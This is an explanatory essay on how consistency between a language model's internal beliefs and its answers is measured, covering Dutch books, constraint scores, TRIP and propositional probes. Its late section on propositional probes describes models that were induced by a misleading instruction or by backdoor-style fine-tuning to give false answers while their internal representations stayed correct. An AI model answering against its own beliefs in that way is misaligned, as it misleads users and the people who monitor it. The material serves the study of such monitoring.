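A check that compares only truth values can miss inconsistencies in a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "John has the apple" a probability of 0.95 and "John does not have the apple" a probability of 0.45. If it labels a proposition true when its probability is above one half, only the first is true, and the model passes the check. But the two probabilities add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

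Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability theory. The axioms have consequences that anyone can check without an answer key:

- The probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1.
- If exactly one of several options must be true, their probabilities add up to 1.
- If one proposition implies another, it can't be the more probable of the two. "Mary has the apple" can't be more probable than "someone has the apple".

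A theorem by Bruno de Finetti combines all such checks into one. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A set of trades in these tickets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and the probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this to score forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall in a certain range below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in a matching range above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. A trader could buy the first two tickets for 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts would cancel whatever the return was, leaving a profit of about 0.033, or about 0.011 per unit staked across the three tickets.

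Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 overlapping events, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Like ρ, this score depends on how much the researchers ask, because adding events can raise it but never lower it. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could also increase it about tenfold. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends fixing one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across different roles.

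The best recent models come close to coherence even on a fairly demanding test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which says that a probability must equal the weighted average of its values in each possible case. In one question, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each is either careful or careless. Given their track records, the probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must then be:

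0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked each model for these probabilities separately, then compared its direct answer for the plant with the probability calculated from its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The other models did less well. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.08, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, averaged 0.37. All seven models were nearly perfect on questions that stated every number and needed only a calculation, except those that chained several claims together. The gaps were largest on questions that chained several claims and described the evidence only in words.

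Some of these gaps are noise. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's gaps varied about as much with the wording, but around values other than zero, so asking again would not remove them. The persistent component was 0.11 for GLM, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini.

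The consistency score for an explicit belief state also depends partly on how the probabilities are read, and the same model can look more than twice as inconsistent under one method as under another. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models whether a given label was correct for a text and, separately, whether it was not correct. When they took Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from the first word of its answer, the sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. The sum was usually too low, and the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average difference fell to 0.122, with sums slightly too high on average. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, the difference was only 0.064. They ran Qwen with its reasoning turned off, so it might do better with reasoning.

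### Checks that are too easy to pass

A model can also satisfy a constraint on probabilities most of the time simply because its stated confidence barely varies. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used questions that take two steps to answer. A model shouldn't be more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone with the first answer supplied, because the second step is easier. A Qwen model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but the rate was 31.0% when confidence was measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. The stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, which left little room for either number to exceed the other. The higher rate could mean that the model's confidence is incoherent or that agreement between samples is a poor measure of it.

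Luck can also help a model pass. If a model chose its beliefs by tossing coins, it would keep "if John has the apple, Mary does not" 75% of the time, because only one of the four combinations of truth values breaks it. It would keep "exactly one of them has the apple" 50% of the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this by rescaling the probability s that a model satisfies a constraint, using the chance level c:

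(s − c) / (1 − c)

The result is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect satisfaction. A probability of 0.8 sounds good, but on the if-then constraint it comes to only 0.2. (They call this score ρ, although it is unrelated to global violation and higher is better.)

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues tested pre-trained models with up to 14 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants. On constraints about negation, the models beat chance in only 16% to 23% of examples. On if-then constraints, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The smallest Gemma 3 model beat chance in 80% of examples, while the largest one tested did so in 45%. The larger models tended to give a specific statement, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", a higher probability than the broader one it implies, "a golden retriever is a mammal". The researchers caution that this doesn't show that larger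 models reason worse overall.

### Consistent beliefs can all be false

Suppose John goes to the kitchen and picks up an apple, while Mary goes to the garden. A model confuses the two people throughout:

| Proposition | Fact | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| John is in the kitchen | true | false |
| John is in the garden | false | true |
| Mary is in the kitchen | false | true |
| Mary is in the garden | true | false |
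| John has the apple | true | false |
| Mary has the apple | false | true |

The beliefs put each person in exactly one place and give the apple exactly one holder. They break no constraint, so ρ and τ are both zero, even though every belief is false. τ doesn't reveal the errors because the constraints do apply and the beliefs satisfy them.

Probabilities can also be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent. Li, He and Li point out that a system could pass all their checks on three-label questions without looking at the text, by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3.

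Consistency and accuracy often go together. Across the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings for coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although the models differed far more in coherence. In all seven models Potash tested, the direct answers with the largest gaps had about two to five times the error of those with the smallest. This is partly because two different answers for the same probability can't both be right. But the longer CLUTRR stories show that one model can be more accurate than another without being more consistent. A consistency score also wouldn't detect the confusion of John and Mary.

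Catching it requires facts from outside the model, which Li and colleagues' framework can include. They write a labelled fact as a constraint whose "if" part always holds. For example, the model should believe that John is in the kitchen, whatever else it believes. If all the constraints are labels of this kind and each forms its own example, ρ and τ both equal the ordinary error rate. Adding even one such label to the story above raises its ρ from zero to 100%.

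## How is an answer compared with the beliefs?

A consistency score depends only on a model's beliefs and leaves its answers out. Comparing an answer with the beliefs takes four steps:

1. Turn the question and the answer into a proposition. "Where is the apple?" and "the kitchen" become "The apple is in the kitchen".
2. Query the belief state at the breakpoint the question refers to. For a question about how things stand at the end of the story, that is the last one.
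3. If no single belief settles the proposition, work out what several beliefs imply together. If the model believes that Mary has the apple and that Mary is in the kitchen, the apple must be in the kitchen.
4. Record agreement if the beliefs imply the proposition, disagreement if they rule it out, and no verdict if they do neither.

Richardson and colleagues, who proposed this check in 2022, trained models that produce both answers and beliefs. They warned that the answers may contradict the beliefs, but never reported how often the two agreed or conflicted. They gave separate accuracies for the answers and the beliefs, which don't determine the rate of agreement.

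### Turning an answer into a proposition

The first step, turning the question and answer into a statement, is trivial for most questions. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) automated it in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, where they checked answers against the source text rather than a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of T5 on examples that pair a question and an answer with the matching statement. A second model then judged whether the text entailed the statement.

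Chen and colleagues examined 300 of the system's mistakes by hand, and only seven came from this conversion. Some of these seven could still mislead a checker. Given the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the answer "Mike Pence", the converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". The answer was wrong, but the statement was true at the time, so a check would accept the answer. With some long questions, the converter copied part of the question and omitted the answer, so a check would test a statement unrelated to the answer.

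Yes-or-no questions don't need a converter this elaborate, but negation can cause problems. If the model answers "no" to "Does Mary have the apple?", the checker could query "Mary does not have the apple" and expect "true". It is probably safer to query "Mary has the apple" and expect "false", because the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested did badly on negated sentences.

A converter must also preserve tense. For one dataset, Richardson and colleagues used the past tense for what held just before an event and the present tense for what held just after it. At the breakpoint after "John closed the oven", the proposition "the oven was open" is true and "the oven is open" is false, so a converter that changed "was" to "is" would query a different belief.

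### Which beliefs settle the question?

A single belief is enough for only some questions. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, sorted the questions in 12 of the bAbI tasks by type. Here is roughly what each type would require of a belief state:

| Question | Beliefs needed |
|---|---|
| Is Mary in the kitchen? | That proposition alone |
| Where is Mary? | One proposition for each place |
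| Where is the apple? | One for each place, or who has it and where that person is |
| Where was the apple before the kitchen? | The same, at earlier breakpoints |
| Who gave the apple to Mary? | Who had it at the breakpoint before she got it |
| What is Mary carrying, or how many things? | One proposition for each object |

The more beliefs a question needs, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong. Suppose each belief is correct 98.5% of the time, independently of the others. Then two beliefs are both correct 97.0% of the time, and five are all correct 92.7% of the time. Counting how many of a story's five objects Mary is carrying takes five beliefs, while checking whether she is in the kitchen takes one, so a disagreement over the count is weaker evidence against the answer.

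For "where" questions, a model that judges each place separately may mark two places as true, or none. Richardson and colleagues had this problem with a dataset that gives nine options for an object's location, and they took the option with the highest score for "true". This always produces exactly one location, even if the model gives every option a low score, so a checker that should be able to return no verdict also needs a minimum score.

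The third step needs rules as well as beliefs, such as the rule that an object is wherever its holder is. Someone has to supply these rules, and a wrong rule produces false alarms. For example, CLUTRR has a rule that a father's wife is the child's mother. Under this rule, the check would record a disagreement if a model reasonably answered that Qiana might be Lisa's stepmother.

Contradictory beliefs can't settle a question. Suppose a model believes that John is in the garden with the apple and that Mary is in the kitchen with the same apple. A program that looked only for supporting beliefs would count both "the garden" and "the kitchen" as correct locations for the apple according to the model's beliefs. It makes more sense to record no verdict and report the contradiction separately.

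### Coverage

Coverage is the share of answers for which the check returns a verdict:

coverage = (agreements + disagreements) / all answers

answer-belief agreement = agreements / (agreements + disagreements)

Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 600 agree with the beliefs, 50 disagree and 350 get no verdict. Coverage, the share of answers that get a verdict, is 65%, and agreement among those answers is 92%. Counting the missing verdicts as agreements would give 95%, and counting them as disagreements would give 60%. As with ρ and τ, the choice of denominator can affect the reported rate more than the model's behaviour does, so the agreement rate is hard to interpret without the coverage.

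Researchers make this choice differently. Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, tests models on physics questions about images, lets the checking program abstain, and reports how often it does. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which studies how consistency and accuracy can differ, counts any unparseable answer as agreeing with nothing.

An answer is harder to classify when the matching belief is "unknown". Suppose the belief state marks "Mary is in the kitchen" as unknown, but the model answers "yes" when asked whether she is there. If the model could have answered "I can't tell", this looks like a disagreement, because the beliefs don't support a "yes". If it had to choose between yes and no, the answer may have been a guess, and it seems fairer to give no verdict.

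Chen and colleagues used the stricter rule in one test. They rejected any answer that the source text didn't entail, even if the text didn't contradict it. This rejected 78.5% of the answers that a model gave to unanswerable questions, but also 17.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones.

Some of the correct answers that such a rule rejects lack support. When asked who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*, a model correctly named Ted Danson, but the text said that he plays a character called Michael without saying that Michael is the bad guy. Cases like this made up 23 of the 100 mistakes that Chen and colleagues examined on one set of questions and 42 of the 100 on another. They argue that the check was right to reject these answers. A developer therefore has to decide whether the check should find wrong answers or unsupported ones.

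Low coverage also limits how many errors the check can find. At 65% coverage, it can catch at most 65% of wrong answers if these are spread evenly over the questions. The actual limit is probably lower, because hard questions are likely to involve facts that the model also marks as unknown.

A developer can make a system's answers more reliable by having it answer fewer questions. Chen and colleagues had a system answer only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. The score was 81.6 when the system used only its own confidence, and 87.1 when it also used the entailment check. However, entailment models trained only on standard inference data did poorly when used alone.

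### How many wrong answers would the check catch?

Without a measured rate of agreement for the 2022 model, we can only work out what rate its accuracies would imply. The illustration below uses yes-or-no questions, each settled by one belief, and assumes that errors in the answers are independent of errors in the beliefs.

On bAbI, the breakpoint model trained for both jobs got 98.5% of propositions and 94.9% of questions right. Out of 1,000 answers, that gives:

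| | Belief right | Belief wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 934.8 (agree) | 14.2 (disagree) |
| Answer wrong | 50.2 (disagree) | 0.8 (agree) |

The check flags every answer that disagrees with the model's beliefs, about 6.4% of answers. About 78% of the flagged answers are wrong, and the rest are right but conflict with a wrong belief. The check flags 98.5% of all wrong answers, missing only those where the belief is also wrong. Of the unflagged answers, 99.9% are right.

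This result relies on the generous assumption that belief errors and answer errors are independent. The same encoder reads the story to produce both, so if it misreads a sentence, the belief and the answer may well both be wrong. In the worst case, all 15 wrong beliefs in 1,000 coincide with wrong answers, so the check misses 15 of the 51 wrong answers and catches the other 36, or about 71%. Every flag then marks a wrong answer, so anyone who followed up only the flags would find the check more trustworthy, even though it misses far more wrong answers than it would if the errors were independent.

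The check gets much worse when the beliefs are less accurate. The same model scored 70.5% on a harder set of bAbI questions, which combine things it had only seen separately in training. Richardson and colleagues don't report belief accuracy for these questions, so the last row below uses the 69.2% from the longer CLUTRR stories, which are a different task and were tested with a different version of the model.

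| Beliefs right | Answers right | Errors | Answers flagged | Flags that mark a wrong answer | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 94.9% | independent | 6.4% | 78% | 98.5% |
| 98.5% | 94.9% | shared as far as possible | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
| 69.2% | 70.5% | independent | 42% | 48% | 69% |

In the last row, the check flags two answers in five, and fewer than half of the flagged answers are wrong. The check still has some use, since 84% of the unflagged answers are right, compared with 70.5% of all answers. But always trusting the belief over the answer would slightly lower accuracy.

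For yes-or-no questions, more than half of the flags mark a wrong answer exactly when the beliefs are right more often than the answers. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because cases where the belief and the answer are both wrong produce no flag, and so reduce flags on wrong answers and flags on right answers equally.

The rule also suggests a minimum confidence for beliefs used in the check. If answers are right 94.9% of the time, a belief with a 60% chance of being right will mostly raise false alarms. The checker could ignore beliefs below about 95% confidence and record no verdict, but it would then check fewer answers. This only works if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning beliefs held at 95% are right about 95% of the time.

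The real bAbI figures would differ from the illustration. The seven tasks behind the 94.9% contain no yes-or-no questions. They ask where people and objects are or were, and who gave what to whom. A wrong answer and a wrong belief can therefore name different places and produce a flag, whereas on a yes-or-no question they would match. However, the 98.5% is an average over all the propositions in the test, and the beliefs needed to answer a question may be harder than average.

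### TRIP, the nearest test in the 2022 paper

Richardson and colleagues ran one test that checks an answer together with the beliefs behind it. It uses TRIP, a set of human-written stories about everyday activities. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021) created TRIP in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* because models were getting right answers for unclear reasons.

Each example is a pair of stories that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. One story ends with Ann writing in the book, and the other with her hearing the telephone ring. A system has to do three things:

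- choose the implausible story (the one where the telephone rings)
- find the two sentences that conflict (the second and the fifth)
- name the physical states behind the conflict (the telephone has no power after the second sentence, but needs power for the fifth)

Each score adds a requirement to the one before it. "Accuracy" is the share of examples in which the model picks the right story. "Consistency" is the share in which it also picks the right pair of sentences, so it does not measure whether a set of beliefs is internally consistent. "Verifiability" also requires the right physical states. Storks and colleagues described these states with 20 attributes, such as whether an object is wet, open or in pieces.

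The baseline was built on RoBERTa, a transformer encoder similar to BERT. On the test set, it chose the right story in 72.9% of examples, the right story and sentences in 19.1%, and the right story, sentences and states in 9.1%. The breakpoint model's scores on the same three measures were 80.6%, 53.8% and 32.4%. So about 40% of the breakpoint model's right answers came with a fully correct explanation, compared with about 12% of RoBERTa's.

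Part of RoBERTa's drop came from choosing the wrong number of sentences, which has little to do with beliefs. It classified each sentence separately as in conflict or not, so it didn't have to choose exactly two. *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding* (2022) found that it chose more or fewer than two in 47.6% of test examples, all of which automatically counted as failures.

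TRIP scores a model's beliefs against human labels, so it doesn't measure whether they agree with the model's own answer. Suppose a model believes that the telephone still has power after it is unplugged, finds no conflict with the ringing, and picks the other story as the implausible one. Its answer fits its beliefs, but TRIP counts the example as a failure at all three levels. A low verifiability score can therefore come from wrong beliefs, from a failure to use correct ones, or from both.

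In Storks and colleagues' analysis of the RoBERTa system on the validation set, the system chose the right story but had both the sentences and the states wrong in 31.4% of examples. In another 31.1%, it had the right states for the conflicting sentences but failed to detect the conflict, and in 11.2% of all examples it also chose the wrong story. This last group, about two fifths of the wrong answers, is the closest TRIP comes to showing answers that contradict the system's own beliefs. A checker that compared the predicted states directly, as in the third step of the procedure, might have flagged many of these answers.

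Training on the final answer made the explanations much worse. When Storks and colleagues also trained the RoBERTa system directly on the choice of story, its validation accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.2%, but verifiability fell from 10.6% to 0.9%. A RoBERTa model trained only to choose the story reached 97% accuracy but produced no explanation to check.

### Newer TRIP results

The breakpoint model no longer has the best TRIP scores. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (Zhang, Storks and colleagues, 2023) compares it with CGLI, the model from *Coalescing Global and Local Information*, and with FCGLI-HAR, the paper's own extension of CGLI. The last column below is the third score divided by the first.

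| System | Right story | Sentences also right | States also right | Right answers with a fully correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2021) | 72.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% | 12% |
| CGLI (2022) | 94.1% | 77.3% | 28.0% | 30% |
| Breakpoint model (2022) | 80.6% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 40% |
| FCGLI-HAR (2023) | 94.3% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 44% |

CGLI is far better than the breakpoint model at choosing the story and finding the sentences, but worse at also getting the physical states right. FCGLI-HAR improves the state predictions by working backwards from the answer. It first chooses the implausible story and deletes the other from its input. Then it chooses the conflicting sentences, deletes the rest, and predicts the physical states.

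If a system chooses its answer first and looks for states afterwards, the states are less useful for checking, because they may justify the answer rather than give an independent reading of the story. An early mistake also carries through, because the system can't go back to text it has deleted. Higher verifiability suggests better explanations, but a checker would learn more from beliefs that the system formed without seeing its answer.

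The same approach works with prompting. Zhang, Storks and colleagues gave InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, four worked examples that went from the story to the sentences to the states. Its verifiability was 23.9%, compared with 10.8% when it handled each task separately and reasoned step by step, but it was slightly worse at choosing the story (72.6% against 75.0%).

More recent tests use an Italian dataset modelled on TRIP, and a Basque translation of it. These show a system one story at a time and ask whether it is plausible. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026), in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, tested Llama-3.1-70B and Latxa-3.1-70B, a model trained for Basque:

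| Model and language | Plausibility | Conflicting sentences | Physical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, Italian | 87.6% | 65.3% | 36.4% |
| Latxa-3.1-70B, Italian | 86.0% | 60.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Basque | 84.8% | 47.7% | 26.8% |
| Latxa-3.1-70B, Basque | 81.5% | 48.1% | 30.5% |

The scores follow the familiar pattern, although some of the first drop is an artefact, because the first score appears to cover all 356 stories and the later ones only the 239 implausible stories. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) similarly found that some models did well on plausibility in the Italian stories without reliably identifying the physical states. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B used only seven of the 14 possible state labels. All these models are well behind the current frontier, so the scores don't show how a 2026 model would do.

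### Measured agreement

Bourigault compares answers with the model's own stated beliefs. For each question about a physical scene, the model must write out the initial state, the change it expects, the resulting state and then its answer. A program checks the states against the known facts of the scene and against physical rules, and separately checks whether the answer fits the states. If the states imply option C but the model answers B, that counts as a contradiction.

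Across seven models, the share of answers that fitted the written states ranged from 72% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 91% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 at 88%. The checking program seems reliable enough for this purpose. On 400 responses that people had also labelled, 93% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 89% of the real ones. It abstained on 2.1% of these judgements. Abstention was mostly a smaller problem here than in checking the physics, where friction or elasticity was sometimes unspecified.

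These rates may be higher than a breakpoint model's would be in the same setting, because the model writes the states first and can read them when it answers. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 contradicted itself in about one answer in eleven. Newer, more capable models may do better.

An agreement check would also miss some bad explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76% of questions correctly, but 18% of those correct answers came with states or changes that failed the program's checks. These make up nearly 14% of all its answers, while only about 9% of its answers contradicted what it had written. So at least about 5% of its answers were correct and agreed with an invalid description.

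### Comparing actions with beliefs

An agent's move can't be turned into a proposition that is true or false. Whether it fits the agent's beliefs also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Okcu and colleagues, who study a model navigating a grid to collect a key and reach a goal, therefore estimate two things: a probability for each state the agent might be in, which they read from its activations with probes, and how much the agent values each state, which they infer from its past moves. Their belief-action gap is:

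gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both expected values use the agent's estimated beliefs, not the true state. Suppose an agent gives an 80% probability to being in a cell where moving right reaches the key, and 20% to being in one where moving up does. If reaching the key is worth 1 and anything else 0, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up 0.2. The gap is therefore 0 for moving right and 0.6 for moving up, whether or not the move actually reaches the key.

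This measure distinguishes a slightly worse move from a senseless one, which a count of disagreements does not. Over 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

The gap's accuracy depends on two estimates, and the estimate of the model's values is the weaker one. In situations held back for testing, the estimated values predicted the model's move 29.2% of the time without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent mismatch between beliefs and moves, especially without reasoning, could therefore come from misjudging what the model was trying to do.

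## When an answer and a belief disagree, which is right?

If a yes-or-no question has a definite answer and a model's answer conflicts with its belief, exactly one of the two is right. How often it is the belief depends on how accurate each is and how often they disagree:

share of disagreements in which the belief is right = 1/2 + (belief accuracy − answer accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate)

Suppose a model's beliefs are right 90% of the time, its answers are right 85% of the time, and the two disagree on 15% of questions. The belief is then right in two thirds of the disagreements.

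This is only an average, and which one is right depends on why they disagree. If an instruction or later training makes a model give false answers, its representation of the text may be unaffected, in which case the belief is more reliable than the answer. Most experiments on this use probes to reconstruct beliefs from an ordinary model's activations, whereas the breakpoint transformer learned to report its beliefs.

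### Beliefs about a text and beliefs about the world

Suppose a story says that John flew to Paris, the capital of Italy. A model that answers "yes" to "Is Paris in Italy?" is right if the question is about the story and wrong if it is about geography. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls these two standards, agreement with the text and agreement with the facts, "fundamentally different", because only the first allows a model to follow a false text.

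A probe trained on facts about the world may partly reflect what the nearby text says. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested probes that classify sentences as true or false, and varied the sentences that came before. The probes generally responded to supporting and contradicting sentences, as they should if they reflect the text, but they often also responded to sentences that should have made no difference.

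The evidence for trusting beliefs over answers mainly concerns beliefs about a text. The evidence on beliefs about the world is much more mixed.

### How propositional probes work

The main evidence about texts comes from *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). A propositional probe turns a model's activations into a list of propositions. It should produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) when the model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru."

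Feng and colleagues find the individual words and then work out which belong together, because a separate probe for every possible proposition would be impractical. The passages in this work draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow 4,260 propositions about where a person lives, what they eat or what job they do.

Four domain probes find the words, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. The country probe has a vector for each country. Peru's vector is the average activation at tokens that mention Peru, minus the average over all countries. To classify a token, the probe takes the dot product of the token's activation with each country's vector. It returns the country with the highest dot product, or "none" if they are all below a threshold.

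The domain probes might find Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but they can't tell who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier that the activation for a name or an attribute is roughly a sum of two parts:

activation = lexical part + binding part

The lexical part represents the word itself. The binding part represents which other words it goes with, so Alice and Laos have matching binding parts. If researchers swap the binding parts of Alice and Bob, the model answers as if Alice lived in Peru.

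To use this, Feng and colleagues had to find the binding subspace, the small set of directions in the activations that carries the binding parts. They did it by removing the pairing and looking for changes that restore it:

1. They move the binding parts of the two names to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the two countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where and gives the correct country a probability of about 0.5.
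2. They shift the activation for Alice slightly in one direction and the activation for Laos in another, with opposite shifts for Bob and Peru.
3. They measure the probability of the correct country again. It rises only if the two directions correspond to each other.

Trying all pairs of directions one by one would take far too long, because each activation has 5,120 numbers. The second derivative of the probability with respect to both shifts, called a Hessian, gives the result for every pair at once. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest directions, which were enough to carry the pairing. They then score how well two tokens match:

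similarity(s, t) = Σ wᵢ² · sᵢ · tᵢ

Here sᵢ and tᵢ are the positions of the two tokens along direction i, and wᵢ is the strength of that direction. The score is high when the tokens lie on the same side along the strong directions.

In the last step, the program matches each country, food or occupation in the passage to the name with the highest similarity. The type of attribute determines the relation, so a country always means LivesIn. Laos should have a higher similarity with Alice than with Bob, which gives LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

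### How good are the probes when nothing is wrong?

Feng and colleagues tested Tulu-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2. Each passage gives a country, a food and an occupation for each of two people, so there are six propositions to recover. They trained the domain probes only on passages in a fixed template ("Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan."). The harder tests used versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short stories, and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model directly about each fact and restricted its answers to the possible values.

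They used two scores. Exact match is the share of passages for which the recovered set of propositions is completely correct. The Jaccard index gives partial credit:

Jaccard index = propositions in both sets / propositions in either set

If a probe gets both foods and both occupations right but swaps the two countries, the recovered and correct sets share four of their eight distinct propositions, so the Jaccard index is 4/8, or 0.5. If it omits only Bob's country, the index is 5/6, or 0.83. Exact match counts both results as failures.

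A program can reach a Jaccard index of 0.33 without working out which attributes belong to which person. If it finds every word but assigns all the attributes to one person, it gets three of the six propositions right and adds three false ones, which gives 3/9. Feng and colleagues got the same index on templated passages when they replaced the binding subspace with a random one.

These are the main results:

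| Passages | Exact match: answers | Exact match: probes | Jaccard: answers | Jaccard: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templated | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rewritten as stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templated, misleading instruction | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, misleading instruction | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
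| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the first three rows, where nothing interferes with the answers, the answers are at least as accurate as the probes. On the rewritten stories, they are clearly more accurate. In at least 38% of those stories, the answers were all correct while the probes made a mistake, and the reverse happened in at most 7%. Trusting the probes whenever the two disagreed would mostly have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

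Many of the probes' mistakes come from failing to find words. On the rewritten stories, the food probe found exactly the right foods in 85% of cases, and the occupation, country and name probes were right in 88%, 92% and 99%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, and the pairing step would account only for the further drop to 55%. In Spanish, the food probe was right in 58% of passages.

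### When something interferes with the answers

The results reverse when an instruction at the start of the input misleads the model into answering wrongly. On templated passages, exact match for the answers falls from 1.00 to 0.07, while the probes stay at 0.98. The answers still have a Jaccard index of 0.49, about what a passage gets when two of its six facts are wrong, so the instruction makes only some of the answers wrong. In almost every disagreement here, the belief is right.

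Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages. This imitates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that only certain inputs trigger. After the fine-tuning, none of the model's answers about Spanish passages were correct, but the probes' Jaccard index on those passages was 0.68, not far below the earlier 0.78.

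The probes' exact match after this training was only 0.09, so in 91% of passages they got at least one of the six propositions wrong or missed it. The errors were typically small, since a passage with one wrong proposition has an index of 5/7, or 0.71. Probes this accurate are enough to show that something is badly wrong with the model's answers as a whole, but they are less useful for finding out what Carol's occupation really is.

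In both tests, the researchers caused the wrong answers themselves. The tests showed that a model's internal representation of a passage can persist when an instruction or training changes its answers about the passage, but not how often this happens in ordinary mistakes. Tulu-2-13b made no mistakes on templated passages without interference, so the probes had no errors to detect.

Gender stereotypes are a more ordinary source of error. In one passage, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The CEO is therefore female. Feng and colleagues compared the model's answers with probes that tested whether the activation for "CEO" matched the one for "female" or "male" more closely. Both methods were more accurate when the passage fitted the stereotype, but the bias was much smaller in the probes.

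They suggest that the stereotype affects the model at two stages, first when it pairs people with attributes and again when it answers. Reading the pairing directly avoids only the second effect. If they are right, the belief is the better guide when it disagrees with the answer, but sometimes both will be biased and agree on the same mistake.

Some of the remaining bias may have come from the probes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, repeated the gender test with a different method. They found that the activation for an attribute contains two numbers, one for the person it belongs to (first, second or third in the text) and one for the type of relation. By reading the first number from words such as "female", they identified the right person in 95% of stereotypical passages and 94% of those that went against the stereotype.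 They used newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much from the models.

### What the probes can't read

Word order can mislead propositional probes. For example, a passage might introduce Alice and Bob and then say that the latter lives in Germany and the former in France. On passages like this, Feng and colleagues measured an exact-match accuracy of 44%. Pairing each country with a person at random would give 25%, and pairing strictly in order of mention would give 0%, so the binding subspace seems to contain information about both meaning and order of mention.

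In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different country for each person raised exact match to 76%. Part of the order effect probably comes from the model itself. Direct questioning failed almost completely on sentences such as "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", because the model tended to give "Alice" as both the first and the second name. The probes did about as well on these sentences as on the other passages.

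The probes are also noisy when there are more than two people. With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

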